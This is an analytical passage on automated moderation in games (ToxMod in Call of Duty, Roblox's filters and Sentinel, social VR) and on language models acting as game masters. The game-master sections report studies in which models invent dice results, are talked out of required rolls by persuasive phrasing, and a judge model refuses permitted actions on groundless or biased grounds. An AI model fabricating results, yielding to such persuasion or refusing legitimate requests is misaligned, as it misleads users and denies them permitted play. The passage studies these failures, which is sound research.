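The number of players exposed to abuse can change independently of the number who reoffend. Suppose Activision penalises 100 players and 80 never offend again, but 80 new offenders replace them. The company could correctly report that 80% did not reoffend, even though everyone else would hear as much abuse as before. First-time offenders are common, and accounted for about half of the infractions in the North American trial.

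The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how long players were tracked, because muted players can't offend by voice until the mute ends and players who have quit the game won't offend at all. Before ToxMod, Activision had reported that at least 20% of players did not reoffend, according to The FPS Review's *Call of Duty*. That figure included offences in text chat, so the rise from 20% to 80% doesn't measure ToxMod's effect.

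The two falls in repeat offenders also imply different rates of decline. A steady fall of 8% a month would total about 28% over the four months from June to October 2024, far less than 67%. Activision introduced what it called improved enforcement in June, which may explain the faster fall, but it did not describe the change.

Sources disagree about which game produced the 50% result. Activision attributed it to the period after Modern Warfare III came out. GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* attributed it to two other games in North America and gave 25% for Modern Warfare III worldwide. Olaizola Rosenblat's case summary places the 50% in the trial months, but her main text gives 25–33% for the trial and 50% for the later release. The result for the worldwide launch could therefore be half what Activision announced.

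The 43% fall is measured from January 2024, when ToxMod was already in use, so it doesn't show how the game would have fared without moderation. Windows Central reported that the figure covered English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers. Activision's 2025 update gives a separate 43% figure, for the fall in repeat offences in Black Ops 6 since December 2024.

Olaizola Rosenblat calls the 28% an increase in "player retention", meaning the share of players who keep coming back. The number probably comes from a count of active players. GamesIndustry.biz's *Modulate* reported that an unnamed game with ToxMod had 6.3% more active players after three days and 27.9% more after 21. Modulate's study of the Call of Duty trial compared active players in its two groups over the same intervals. If the groups began equal in size and the companies followed the same people, the percentage increase in active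 players would equal the relative increase in retention. Even then, a 28% rise could mean that 64% of players stayed instead of 50%, or 12.8% instead of 10%.

### Did players change, or only the detections?

ToxMod is both the intervention and the tool that measures its effect. Detected abuse falls if players behave better, but also if they move their conversation to Discord, learn words that the model misses, or turn off their microphones. It also falls if the operator raises the threshold or monitors fewer people. Counts from before and after a change in who is monitored are not comparable. Ubisoft made such a change in the shooter Rainbow Six Siege, where it later limited ToxMod's analysis to players with enough previous reports or penalties, according to Modulate's *How Rainbow Six® Siege Took Back Its Voice Chat with ToxMod*.

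A control group solves much of this problem because the same detector can score moderated and unmoderated players at the same time. The North American trial had one, which makes it the strongest evidence from the companies. The trial's reliability depends on how Activision formed the groups. Random assignment would make them similar at the start, but if Activision picked certain lobbies, the players there might already have differed from the rest. Both companies also had an interest in a good result, since Activision wanted to show progress and Modulate wanted customers.

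In Grand Theft Auto Online, the share of players who broke the voice rules in a given week fell by about 85%, from 3.2% in an October 2023 pilot to 0.49% in the last quarter of 2025. Such a large fall is hard to dismiss, but the game was also gaining players, and its voice chat is off by default. If the percentage covers all players, newcomers who never turn on voice chat would lower it even if no one's behavior improved.

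Better evidence that penalties change behaviour predates ToxMod. In *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (2024), Li, Kocielnik and colleagues from the California Institute of Technology and Activision studied Modern Warfare II between February and April 2023, when player reports triggered enforcement. They compared moderated players with unmoderated ones. To reduce the influence of false reports, they included only players whom human moderators eventually acted against. Moderation lowered disruptive behaviour by up to 70%, and worked better within three days of an offence than after a week. Penalised players also played up to 12% fewer matches a day. The study covered cheating, usernames and text as well as voice, so the 70% is a maximum across several offences, not an estimate for spoken abuse.

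### Choosing whom to monitor

Analysing all speech is expensive, so Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, also at Caltech, looked for a way to choose which players to monitor. In their model, an operator decides at the start of each match whose voice chat to monitor. Monitoring a player has a fixed cost, *c*, and detecting abuse is worth 1, so it is worth monitoring any player whose chance of being abusive exceeds *c*.

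When a game is new, nobody knows those chances. The operator has to spend some monitoring on learning them, which makes this a bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit": a gambler facing a row of them must try several to find the one that pays best. The researchers' algorithm estimates each player's chance from eight facts, including skill, recent reports and whether the player is teamed with friends. It then monitors the player if:

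estimated chance + *δ* × standard error > *c*

The standard error measures the uncertainty in the estimate, and *δ* sets how much the operator values learning. Suppose that *c* is 0.10% and a player's estimated chance is 0.06%. If the standard error is small, the algorithm does not monitor the player. If *δ* times the standard error is 0.05%, the total is 0.11%, which is above *c*, so the algorithm monitors the player to collect more data. It updates its estimates every evening.

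The team tested this on 207 million player appearances from the first month of Modern Warfare III, of which ToxMod had flagged about one in 2,700. They replayed the records as if the operator had monitored only some players. When it monitored 30% of appearances, the algorithm found 72% of the flagged abuse. A simpler rule, which sampled players at random and kept monitoring anyone it had caught, found 48%.

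Morrier and colleagues conclude that context predicts abuse better than a player's record does, which counts against the idea that toxicity comes from a few bad people. But few players had time to build up a record, because the average player appeared in only about 24 matches and there was only one flag per 2,700 appearances. With a year of data, a player's record might predict abuse much better.

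Playing with friends was one of the strongest predictors of being flagged. The study estimated that having a teammate from one's own party multiplied the odds of a flag by about 4.8, other things being equal. Players who had recently filed reports were also slightly more likely to be flagged, so reporting abuse could raise a player's own chance of being monitored.

### What abuse does to continued play

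A second Caltech paper, *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024), estimates how abuse affects the time until a player's next match. A bad match can cause both the swearing and the decision to stop playing, so directly comparing players who heard abuse with those who didn't would be misleading. The researchers instead used the past behaviour of the other people in the match. A player who happens to be matched with people who were abusive in earlier matches with others is more likely to hear abuse, for reasons unrelated to how the current match is going.

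After a loss, hearing abuse from one opponent lengthened the average wait before players returned by about 61 hours, compared with 24 hours after a win. Abuse from a teammate added 16 to 17 hours whatever the result. These are averages, so a few players who stay away for weeks could account for much of the delay.

The method assumes that players with an abusive past affect others only through what they say. That is doubtful, since someone who screams at teammates may also sabotage them, and the estimate would attribute the effects of both to the language. For 35% of the flagged statements, the researchers did not know who had been exposed. They argue that these gaps in the data were probably random. Activision funded the work and employed one of the authors.

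The effect on each listener is large, but ToxMod flagged so little that the effect on the whole game is small. Multiplying the delays by the chance of exposure, which was below 0.1% per match, gives an average delay of about a minute per match. Removing every flagged insult is very unlikely to produce 28% more active players. But Modulate found that at least 25% of players in the trial's control group had been exposed to severe harassment. At the rate in the Caltech data, a player would need more than 300 matches to have a one-in-four chance of exposure. The trial may have used a much more sensitive detector, or moderation may also discourage unpleasantness that ToxMod never flags. If neither is true, something else must explain the 28% increase.

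The paper complicates the case for monitoring friends. Abuse from teammates in the same party had no significant effect on when players returned, perhaps because much of it was banter. If ToxMod wrongly flags banter as abuse, an algorithm that treats its flags as correct would send still more monitoring to groups of friends. The argument for monitoring them is that abusive language spread quickly inside parties. Hearing it from a party member raised a player's chance of using it by 60 to 69 percentage points, although friendly trash talk also involves trading insults.

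### Accents, reclaimed slurs and trash talk

A classifier can make more kinds of errors with speech than with text. If a speaker's accent or dialect is rare in the training data, the program may transcribe a harmless word as a slur. It may also mistake a community's ordinary loudness or intonation for anger. Modulate told PC Gamer that it had trained its model on speakers from many backgrounds.

The clearest published accuracy figure is for Grand Theft Auto Online, where Modulate reports a precision above 98%, meaning that fewer than one flag in 50 is wrong. People check this figure every week on a sample that Modulate supplies. If the same rate had applied to the 2 million accounts that Activision had penalised by January 2024, and no moderator had caught the errors, up to 40,000 accounts would have been penalised wrongly.

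A single precision figure can also hide a high error rate for a minority of speakers. Suppose 5% of flags fall on speakers with a certain accent and a fifth of those are wrong. If only about 1% of the other flags are wrong, overall precision is still 98%. Modulate's policy of not identifying speakers' ethnicity protects privacy but makes such a gap harder to find in live data. Recordings from volunteers who state their own accent and dialect would be a better test.

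The same policy shapes how ToxMod treats reclaimed slurs. It rates a slur as much more severe if it clearly offends someone in the conversation than if it fits in naturally. This is more sensible than a list of banned words, but a target who laughs along to avoid worse treatment will make abuse look friendly. The speaker's guilt also depends on who else is in the lobby. Activision's code of conduct bans discriminatory language and has no exception for reclaimed words, so the exception exists only in the model, where players can't read it. In Fuller's terms, this is a failure of both promulgation and congruence.

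Trash talk has the opposite problem, because the written rule is too broad. Activision's enforcement policy forbids "aggressive" language in a shooting game, but the company also assures players that it does not target their competitive spirit, so the model has to find the boundary. In Rainbow Six Siege, ToxMod at first flagged "let's kill him" as a threat, although players constantly say it about opponents. Ubisoft found the mistake during a four-week trial without penalties, and Modulate corrected it. New slang will keep causing such errors. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) reports that in written chat, even advanced systems wrongly flag many unfamiliar terms and miss many disguised ones.

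The usual reply to these worries is that relying on player reports misses most abuse. Activision found that players had reported only one in five of the cases that ToxMod detected. In slides published by the US National Academies, Modulate cited a finding that just 8% of players ever report harassment, and noted that a groomed child may not know there is anything to report. Many reports are also unusable. The game company Riot could act on only 10.8% of those it received.

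This is a strong case for listening to voice chat, especially where children are at risk. It is a weaker defence of ToxMod's judgments, because the one-in-five figure is calculated as if every detection were real abuse. Some of the unreported cases were surely abuse that people had learned to tolerate, but others may have been jokes that bothered nobody. A report shows that someone objected, or wanted to appear to, so a moderator should know whether anyone filed one.

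Mistakes are hard to undo. Under Activision's policy, players can appeal only permanent bans, so a muted player has to wait. Activision promises to reverse a permanent ban only if someone had hacked the account. The listed grounds do not include the model mishearing a word or the target being a friend who was laughing. Account holders are also responsible for anything said on their account, even by a younger brother who picks up the headset. In November 2025, Activision announced that it would soon notify players who report abuse once it had processed their report, but muted players still cannot appeal.

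## Text and voice moderation in Roblox and social virtual reality

On Roblox, people play games that other users have built, and many of the players are children. In July 2025, users sent about 6.1 billion chat messages and spoke for 1.1 million hours each day, in 28 languages (Roblox, 2025). Roblox estimates that checking the chat messages by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock. By comparison, a few dozen moderators could review all 22,000 penalties that Activision issues daily. Roblox therefore leaves routine decisions to models and keeps staff for rare cases, complex investigations and appeals.

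### Blocking or rewriting a message before anyone reads it

Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a text filter with three layers. The first is a set of written rules, which can block new phrases within minutes of a news event. Small, fast models then look for particular violations, such as swearing or sharing a phone number, but they reason poorly and miss new slang. When their results are uncertain, a very large model considers more of the context and decides. Very large models are too slow to check every message and tend to flag violations that aren't there. Roblox says the new system reduced the number of undetected messages containing personal information by a factor of 20.

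Roblox trains its moderation systems to err on the side of removal. It has also released a version of its personal-information filter, including thresholds that an anti-cheat team would keep secret. The released threshold is 0.55 for sharing personal information and only 0.10 for trying to move someone to another app, a common step in grooming. Roblox may use different thresholds on its own platform.

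A blocked message appears to other players as a row of hash marks. Since March 2026, the filter has rewritten some messages instead, starting with profanity, so "Hurry tf up!" might appear as "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the message was rephrased. The original still counts as a violation, and a player who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before.

Stopping a message before delivery prevents harm that a later ban could not undo, such as a stranger learning a child's phone number. Habitat's staff similarly made theft impossible inside the city. But their code applied one simple test to everybody, whereas Roblox's filter has to judge each message, and hardly anyone can check its judgment. When Call of Duty mutes a player, the others in the lobby have heard the remark and could say that it was a joke. On Roblox, only the sender and the company know what a blocked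 message said, so other players can't object on the sender's behalf or notice that the filter keeps blocking a harmless word from one dialect.

The sender may not know why a message was filtered either. Roblox concedes that hash marks can leave people not knowing how to rephrase. It began sending real-time warnings in 2025, and in experiments with text chat, warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5%. The reduction would probably have been larger if most senders had simply not known the rules.

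When a model rewrites a message, other players read words that the sender did not choose. This hardly matters for a message like "Hurry up!", but if the model mistakenly changes a sentence's meaning, the sender appears to have said something else. Readers know that the message was changed but can't see the original.

### Precision and recall in the voice classifier

Roblox can't hold back live speech in the same way. Its classifier assesses speech within 15 seconds. If the speech breaks a policy, Roblox notifies the speaker which one and offers an appeal, which muted Call of Duty players do not get. Speakers who commit further violations can lose access to voice chat.

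Roblox first released a version of its voice safety classifier to the public in 2024. The third version came out in June 2026 with Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). This version scores short audio clips separately for each of eight kinds of violation, including harassment and asking for personal information. Roblox trained it on 29,000 hours of speech labelled by people and 250,000 hours labelled by other software, so it may reproduce that software's mistakes.

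Two measures describe how well such a model works. *Recall* is the share of real violations that it catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. For English, Roblox reports a recall of 67.9% and a precision of 68.5%, at a threshold where the model flags 1% of harmless clips. These figures imply that about 3.1% of the English test clips contained abuse. In 10,000 such clips, the results would be roughly as follows:

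| | Abusive clips | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 97 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,593 |

Recall is 210 out of the 310 abusive clips, and precision is 210 out of the 307 flagged clips. Both happen to be about 68%. As with cheating bans, precision depends on how common real violations are. If only one clip in 1,000 were abusive, recall would stay the same, but precision would fall to 6%.

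Roblox's precision figures for different languages are also hard to compare, because precision depends on how common abuse is in each test. Because Roblox set the threshold in every language so that the model flags 1% of harmless clips, higher precision in a language doesn't mean that its speakers are falsely accused less often. Precision is higher in Arabic (79.5%) than in English because abuse was more common in the Arabic test, at about 11% of clips. With the English share of abuse, Arabic precision would be about 49%. Recall is the fairer comparison, and it ranges from 75.2% in Polish to 30.2% in Arabic and 29.5% in Czech. Weighted by the languages that Roblox's users speak, recall is 61%.

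Roblox says that it uses AI only when the AI has significantly higher precision and recall than "humans at scale". The qualifier "at scale" is important because a careful moderator might well judge a single clip more accurately than the classifier, but no staff could listen to a million hours of audio a day.

### Sentinel and the search for grooming

A groomer can build a child's trust for weeks without sending a message that any filter would block. Roblox has used a system called Sentinel since late 2024 to look for such patterns across many messages, and released it publicly in August 2025. Sentinel turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with two collections of past chat: messages from users with long, clean records, and about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment (Roblox,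 2025). "Hey, how are you?" is closer to the first collection, while "Where are you from?" is closer to the second and raises the sender's risk score.

One such question proves nothing, so Sentinel looks at how a user's scores are distributed over time. An average would hide a few alarming messages among hundreds of friendly ones. Suppose one user sends 200 messages, half scoring 0.04 and half 0.06, and another sends 195 that score 0.03 and five that score 0.83. Both average 0.05, but the first user's scores have a skewness of zero and the second's have a skewness of about 6, because a few high values stretch the distribution to one side. Sentinel flags the second pattern and corrects for message volume so that users don't look dangerous merely because they talk a lot.

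Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, review the cases that Sentinel flags. In the first half of 2025, the system helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, or roughly one report for every 900 million messages. Human review is necessary because such harm is so rare. A system that flagged even 1% of harmless messages would produce about 61 million false alarms a day.

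Roblox did not say how many flagged users the analysts cleared. The choice of examples could also introduce bias. If the text filter often penalises a group of speakers by mistake, fewer of them will have clean records, and the collection of safe chat will contain less of their ordinary speech.

### Three million appeals

The fullest figures on Roblox's decisions cover the European Union, where the law requires the company to publish them. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists 2,563,531 measures that the company took on its own initiative, meaning without a report from a user or anyone else. Software alone took 1,813,995 of them, or 71%. Users also filed more than three million appeals:

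| Decision appealed | Appeals | Fully reversed | Partly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | 374,241 | 95,266 (25%) | 25,407 (7%) |
| Suspension or termination of an account | 2,755,763 | 295,591 (11%) | 39 (under 0.1%) |
| Total | 3,130,004 | 390,857 (12%) | 25,446 (1%) |

Nearly 300,000 reversed account penalties in one year is a lot, but it doesn't show that 11% of penalties were mistakes. People who know they are guilty may not appeal, and some innocent children won't know how. Roblox also considers an appellant's behaviour on the platform, so it may have reversed some penalties out of leniency. The figures also don't give an error rate for automated decisions. There were more appeals than measures Roblox took on its own initiative, probably because many appeals concerned penalties that began with a user's report.

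The median appeal took less than an hour. It is not entirely clear who decides appeals. Roblox's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* said that moderators evaluate them "holistically", and the company's July 2025 post also said that people do this. The 2025 report has a similar sentence about what is considered in appeals, but that sentence does not mention moderators.

The report also does not specify whether a blocked chat message counts as a measure. Most blocked messages probably do not, since a filter that handles billions of messages a day would be expected to block far more than 2.6 million in a year. If so, the decisions that Roblox makes most often are missing from its best public record of errors.

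EU users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body, but very few do. Roblox received 247 such complaints in 2025, about one for every 11,000 appeals it had rejected. The bodies ruled on 89 of them and found at least partly against Roblox in 27, or 30%. The median case took 43 days.

### Gesture, distance and touch

In social virtual reality (VR), people wear headsets and control an avatar by moving their head and hands. One user can harass another without speaking, by standing too close, blocking their way or reaching for their avatar. A program can easily measure the distance between two avatars, but telling a hug from a grope is much harder, because the movements may be identical and the difference is whether the other person welcomes them.

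The main social VR services relied heavily on tools that didn't require them to judge whether contact was welcome. In 2022, Meta gave Horizon Worlds a personal boundary that kept avatars about four feet apart by default. VRChat and Rec Room let users mute or block people who bothered them, and the host of a private room could remove a guest. Like Habitat's city limits, a boundary works without accusing anyone or requiring appeals, though it also prevents welcome hugs. Muting and blocking leave the judgment to the person contacted, who knows best, but they work only after something has gone wrong, and the offender can move on to someone else.

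Roblox is trying to automate moderation decisions that depend on context. In PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says “chat will remain off”* (2026), Mohamed El Sheakh, who runs its business in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, described a system that evaluates content, avatars, movements and settings together. This can catch things that look innocent in isolation, such as an ordinary avatar beside an obscene drawing. The rollout began with avatars and drawings, and the system was shutting about 5,000 servers a day, according to Fox News' *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case*. A server here is one running copy of a game, so closing it removes everyone in it, including the people the offender was bothering. Digital Reviews reported that Roblox is working on ways to remove only the offender.

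Two of the VR services have since announced closures or cuts. Rec Room, which gained 150 million users over a decade but never became sustainably profitable, set its closure for 1 June 2026, according to UploadVR's *Rec Room Is Shutting Down In June*. Meta announced that Horizon Worlds would leave its Quest headsets on 15 June and continue on phones. Sutrich's *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR* reports that Meta's chief technology officer later said existing worlds would stay playable in VR. But Meta's notice said that nobody could update VR worlds after that date. Creators therefore can't redesign those worlds to stop new forms of harassment.

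### Child safety and errors in both directions

Protecting children is the strongest reason to automate moderation, because grooming can do lasting damage before anyone reports it. Since January 2026, Roblox has required everyone who wants to chat to pass a facial age check, which determines whom they can talk to. Roblox told the British regulator Ofcom that the software's estimates for under-18s are off by 1.4 years on average. If the software takes a 12-year-old for 13, the child gains access to voice chat and to conversations with 17-year-olds. The opposite error takes voice chat away from a 13-year-old. Parents can correct a child's age only once.

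In September 2025, after working with regulators, Roblox turned off chat for users of all ages in most of the Middle East. More than a year later, it still had no effective tools for moderating Arabic chat (Al Shouk, 2026). El Sheakh said in 2026 that chat would stay off until Arabic moderation came closer to the English system, which detects 98% of attempts to share personal information. The shutdown protects children, but it also silences millions of people who have broken no rule and have no individual decision to appeal.

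Safety systems can also punish innocent people directly. In *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, Washenko (2026) reported in July that a bug in the chat platform's safety systems may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans starting in May 2026. These bans built up over weeks, whereas the Apex Legends mistake came with a single update.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Roblox fait l’objet de près de 200 poursuites liées à des accusations* that, by November 2026, nearly 200 American families had accused Roblox of letting adults pose as minors to approach their children. Roblox wants to settle these disputes outside the courts, and two US senators are trying to stop it. Private arbitration could compensate a family, but the public would learn much less about what the company's systems had missed.

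When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tested Roblox in 2026, it found that adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent, and that strangers could see children's profiles and lists of connections. Better classifiers would not have fixed these failures, because they came from the platform's settings and involved no forbidden message to detect. Roblox maintained that it was obeying the law but agreed to change the settings within three months and to hire an independent auditor, the first that eSafety has required under Australia's Online Safety Act. If Roblox breaks the agreement, eSafety can take it to court. Roblox therefore answers to a forum of the kind Bovens describes. However, the auditor will assess how well the safety measures work, and none of the commitments that eSafety listed requires a count of the innocent users punished under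 those measures.

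## Language models as game masters

Game masters mostly deal with situations that no rule covers, unlike moderation and anti-cheat systems. In Dungeons & Dragons (D&D), the best-known tabletop role-playing game, each player controls one character and can attempt anything they can describe. A Dungeon Master plays everyone else, from innkeepers to dragons, and plans the overall story.

Suppose a player wants to enter a castle and offers the guard ten gold coins. The adventure book doesn't mention bribes, so the game master has to work out what the player is trying to do, decide how hard it would be with this particular guard, and set a number for the player to reach on a 20-sided die. After the roll, the game master describes the result and remembers it. The player should now have ten fewer coins, and if the party returns a month later, the guard should recognise them.

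Human game masters do most of this by talking, so researchers and players often suggest language models for the job, according to *Large Language Models and Games* (2024). One of the first notable attempts was AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on a version of the early model GPT-2. The game had no dice and did not track the state of its world.

Earlier programs adjusted game worlds to their players without using language. Left 4 Dead, a cooperative zombie shooter that Valve released in 2008, has an "AI Director" that estimates how much stress the players are under. It sends more zombies until the tension peaks, then holds them back for a while. The Director paces the game as a game master would, but it can't rule on an action that Valve wrote no code for, such as bribing a zombie.

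### One bribe, two designs

In the simplest design, the language model receives instructions, the story so far and the player's latest message, and writes what happens next. If the player tries to bribe a guard, it might write that the guard pockets the coins and steps aside. That one sentence sets the difficulty of the bribe, decides the outcome and serves as the only record of it. The model may write that the player rolled a 14, but no die was rolled, and the model produces whatever number suits the story. A real 20-sided die would show 14 or more 35% of the time.

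Nothing subtracts the ten coins either. If the player later asks how much money is left, the model has to find the bribe in the text and calculate the balance. A long game eventually exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The bribe may then appear only in a summary or be lost entirely.

The alternative is to let the model propose changes and have ordinary code carry them out. For the bribe, this could work as follows:

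1. The program gives the model the player's message, the relevant facts (25 coins, a guard, a closed gate) and a list of permitted changes.
2. The model proposes a persuasion roll with a difficulty of 15. If it succeeds, ten coins go to the guard and the gate opens.
3. The code checks that the player has ten coins and that the guard is present.
4. The code rolls the die and adds the character's bonus, say 3. The player needs a 12 or more, which has a 45% chance.
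5. If the roll succeeds, the code changes 25 coins to 15 and marks the gate as open. The model then describes the scene.

The model can no longer invent the roll or lose the coins, but it still has a lot of influence because it sets the difficulty. If it had chosen 10, the chance of success would have been 70%. The list of permitted changes also limits what can happen. The model may write that the grateful guard hands over a key, but the player doesn't have one unless the key is in the game state. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the game also has to represent an item and execute what it does.

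Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues tested a small version of this design in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity. The model could propose only three kinds of change: moving an object, opening a blocked place and moving the player. These changes involved no dice, but code checked each one before applying it. Eight people played two short scenarios in English or Spanish, with either Llama 3 70B or Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model, and all finished both scenarios.

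Players could still be inventive, because the designers had listed possible changes to the world instead of possible actions. In one scenario, the designers expected players to get into a locked garden with a key or a hammer. One player climbed through a window that the description happened to mention, and the system allowed it.

### Forgotten facts and invented rolls

Keeping track of a game is hard for a language model, even one trained for the task. The model in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) got the complete state of a D&D game right only 58% of the time, which suggested that the task needed more than a language model.

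Early systems could rely on a person to catch such mistakes. In *CALYPSO*, Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave Dungeon Masters an assistant based on GPT-3 and ChatGPT and studied its use for four months in a game with 71 participants. The assistant summarised monsters and suggested ideas, while the Dungeon Master decided what to tell the players. It sometimes made up facts, such as telepathic giant spiders and a frost salamander with wings. When one user typed a command for a separate dice-rolling program, the assistant also replied, inventing a result of 18 for a yeti's stealth roll.

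Dungeon Masters welcomed some invention from the assistant. They found its first summaries helpful in 13 encounters and unhelpful in seven. The researchers then told the model to draw on mythology and common sense instead of just condensing the rulebook. The new version was helpful in 55 encounters and unhelpful in two, although it made up more. A Dungeon Master could keep the mottled fur it gave to a pack of magical dogs and ignore the salamander's wings. With a fully automated game master, nobody can filter out such details before the players hear them.

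*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of the two designs. The first version of their game, ChatRPG, sent GPT-4 the whole conversation with each request. Eight players tried it and said they would play again, but many noticed that details such as the number of enemies changed. The game sometimes failed to keep track of an item that a player had just picked up, and it got worse as the story grew longer.

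The second version split the job between two AI agents. A Narrator tells the story and can call small programs that wound characters, heal them or resolve a fight, while an Archivist records characters and places in a database. In one example, a player swings a sword at a castle guard. The Narrator rates the player's chance of hitting as medium and the guard's as low, then calls the battle program. The program reports that the guard has lost 12 of his 40 health points and missed his attack, and the Narrator turns this into prose.

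Twelve people played both versions. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating for the story's coherence rose from 1.00 to 2.25, and their sense of mastery rose from 0.68 to 2.33. The second version did significantly better on nine of 14 measures, though several of these results barely reached statistical significance, and with so many comparisons one or two could be due to chance. Ratings of how well the story adapted to the player did not improve significantly, which makes sense because better records keep a world consistent but don't help the model predict what a player wants.

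Code doesn't eliminate errors about the game state. Ziyi Zeng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Pennsylvania built the D&D combat simulator in *Setting the DC*, where models play the Dungeon Master, the heroes and the monsters. According to ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice*, a model has to call functions that check the line of sight, roll the attack and subtract health points, and can't simply write that a goblin hits someone. Even so, models sometimes attempted attacks they had just checked and found to be invalid, and others kept attacking dead enemies.

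Claude 3.5 Haiku made errors about the state of the game in 1% of its actions and DeepSeek-V3 in 4.3%. Petrova (2026) reports in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points* that these errors became more common as the conversation grew. Each fight lasted only ten turns, according to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, so a months-long campaign would be a much harder test. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The code also makes each mistake less serious. A model that tries to attack a dead goblin may waste a turn, but the goblin stays dead in the game state.

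Such a system can still lose any information its designers gave it no place to store. Góngora and colleagues' program stored objects, places and characters but not earlier conversations, and some errors arose when players referred to details it had not saved. If the castle guard promised to let the party out again before dawn, a list of coins and gates would not include the promise. ChatRPG's Archivist can record almost anything, but a model must first identify the promise as worth recording.

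A game master that keeps its facts in the conversation also has trouble keeping secrets. A human game master may know from the start that the guard is a spy, but a chat model can keep that fact only in text, so it can't hide it from a player who can read all the text. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Gemini 3 was asked about its secret word and replied that it had no hidden memory and had been choosing words to fit the blanks as it went along. A game master model could similarly make the guard a spy only once the player suspects him, and the player would never know that the earlier clues had meant nothing.

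Gemini 3 offered to print a hash of the word at the start, a code that anyone can calculate from the word but is very hard to reverse. At the end, the player could check that the revealed word produced the same code. This is a good idea, but ordinary software should store the word and calculate the hash, because a model with no private memory could lose the word after printing the code. The software could also keep the guard's secret in a file that the model can read but the player can't.

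### Talking the model out of a dice roll

Players of ChatRPG's first version complained that it was too permissive. Language models learn to be helpful, and they can treat a player's attempt to get past a guard as a request for help. The best measurements of this tendency are in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Call of Cthulhu is a horror game in which characters mostly investigate, and its rules require a dice roll when an action is risky and failure would matter.

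The researchers asked 22 models, released between January 2025 and June 2026, whether particular actions needed a roll. Three of these models had also written the scenarios, and experienced players had checked the correct answers. Each action came in four phrasings:

| How the player describes the action | Example | Required rolls that the models waived |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.6% |
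| Leaving out the risk | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.8% |
| Claiming expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.6% |
| Giving a plausible but irrelevant reason | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.1% |

Nearly all the errors favoured the player. On average, the models waived 9.3% of required rolls but called for an unnecessary one in 0.08% of routine actions. Newer models were not reliably stricter. When the player gave a plausible reason, GPT-5.4 waived 43% of required rolls, more than the older GPT-5 did. The overall average depends heavily on which model wrote the test, since scenarios and phrasings by Gemini 3.5 Flash produced eight times as many errors as those by GPT-5.4. The comparison between the four phrasings is more reliable because they all describe the same action in the same situation.

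A code-based design doesn't solve this problem if the model decides whether to call the dice program, because a player can still talk the model out of using it, however fair the dice are. A designer could require a roll for every attempt to climb a wall or pass a guard, but would then have to foresee those attempts, which is work the model was supposed to take over.

Code can also carry out a model's bad ruling. In Góngora and colleagues' second scenario, players had to solve a riddle to open a cell. Two players gave wrong answers, and the model proposed opening the cell anyway, even though its instructions included the right answer. The code could not judge the answers, so it opened the cell. But the design made the error easier to find than it would have been from the story alone, because the log contained the player's answer and the model's proposed change.

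Another approach is to have a second model judge each action before the game master sees it. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built a D&D-like game with such a judge and tried 11 ways of persuading it to allow forbidden actions, including begging, flattery, jokes and false claims about the rulebook. The judge usually rejected these actions, though Llama 3.3 allowed them much more often than the smaller Gemma 2. However, six of the nine experienced players who tried the game said the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around.

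The judge also refused actions it should have allowed. It stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical, which is debatable in a fantasy world. When a female character tried to explore alone, it refused because she was "a girl", although it allowed a male character to do the same. Code would not have corrected this ruling, because the refusal came before any change reached the game state. For an ordinary action such as walking through an open door, it is safer to let the code decide without calling a model.

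A game master model can also enforce rules from outside the game. In ChatRPG, OpenAI's content filters sometimes interrupted players' violent fight scenes. OpenAI, which supplied the model, therefore helped decide what could happen in a fantasy battle, although it did not operate the game and the players had not agreed to its rules as part of the game.

### Steering players back to the plot

If a model accepts every idea from players, the story can become incoherent, but if it protects the plot too strictly, players' choices stop mattering. CriticaLLM leaned towards protecting the plot. Eight of the nine players found the story at least mostly coherent, but six felt that their choices had little or no impact. Berlaimont and colleagues attributed this to a conflict between keeping the original plot and adapting it to players. They also gave the model only a summary and the last three rounds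 of play, so a player's long-term plan could easily be missing from its input.

The third version of ChatRPG uses a narrative graph to follow a prewritten adventure. Each point on the graph is an important event, and each connection has conditions written as yes-or-no questions. For example, the party might have to defeat a wolf and find some tracks before it can reach the ruins. One agent checks whether an action is compatible with the graph, another updates the party's progress, and the Narrator describes the result. In a test with 12 players, nearly all the required events took place, but one player who wanted to spare a giant spider found no way to do so.

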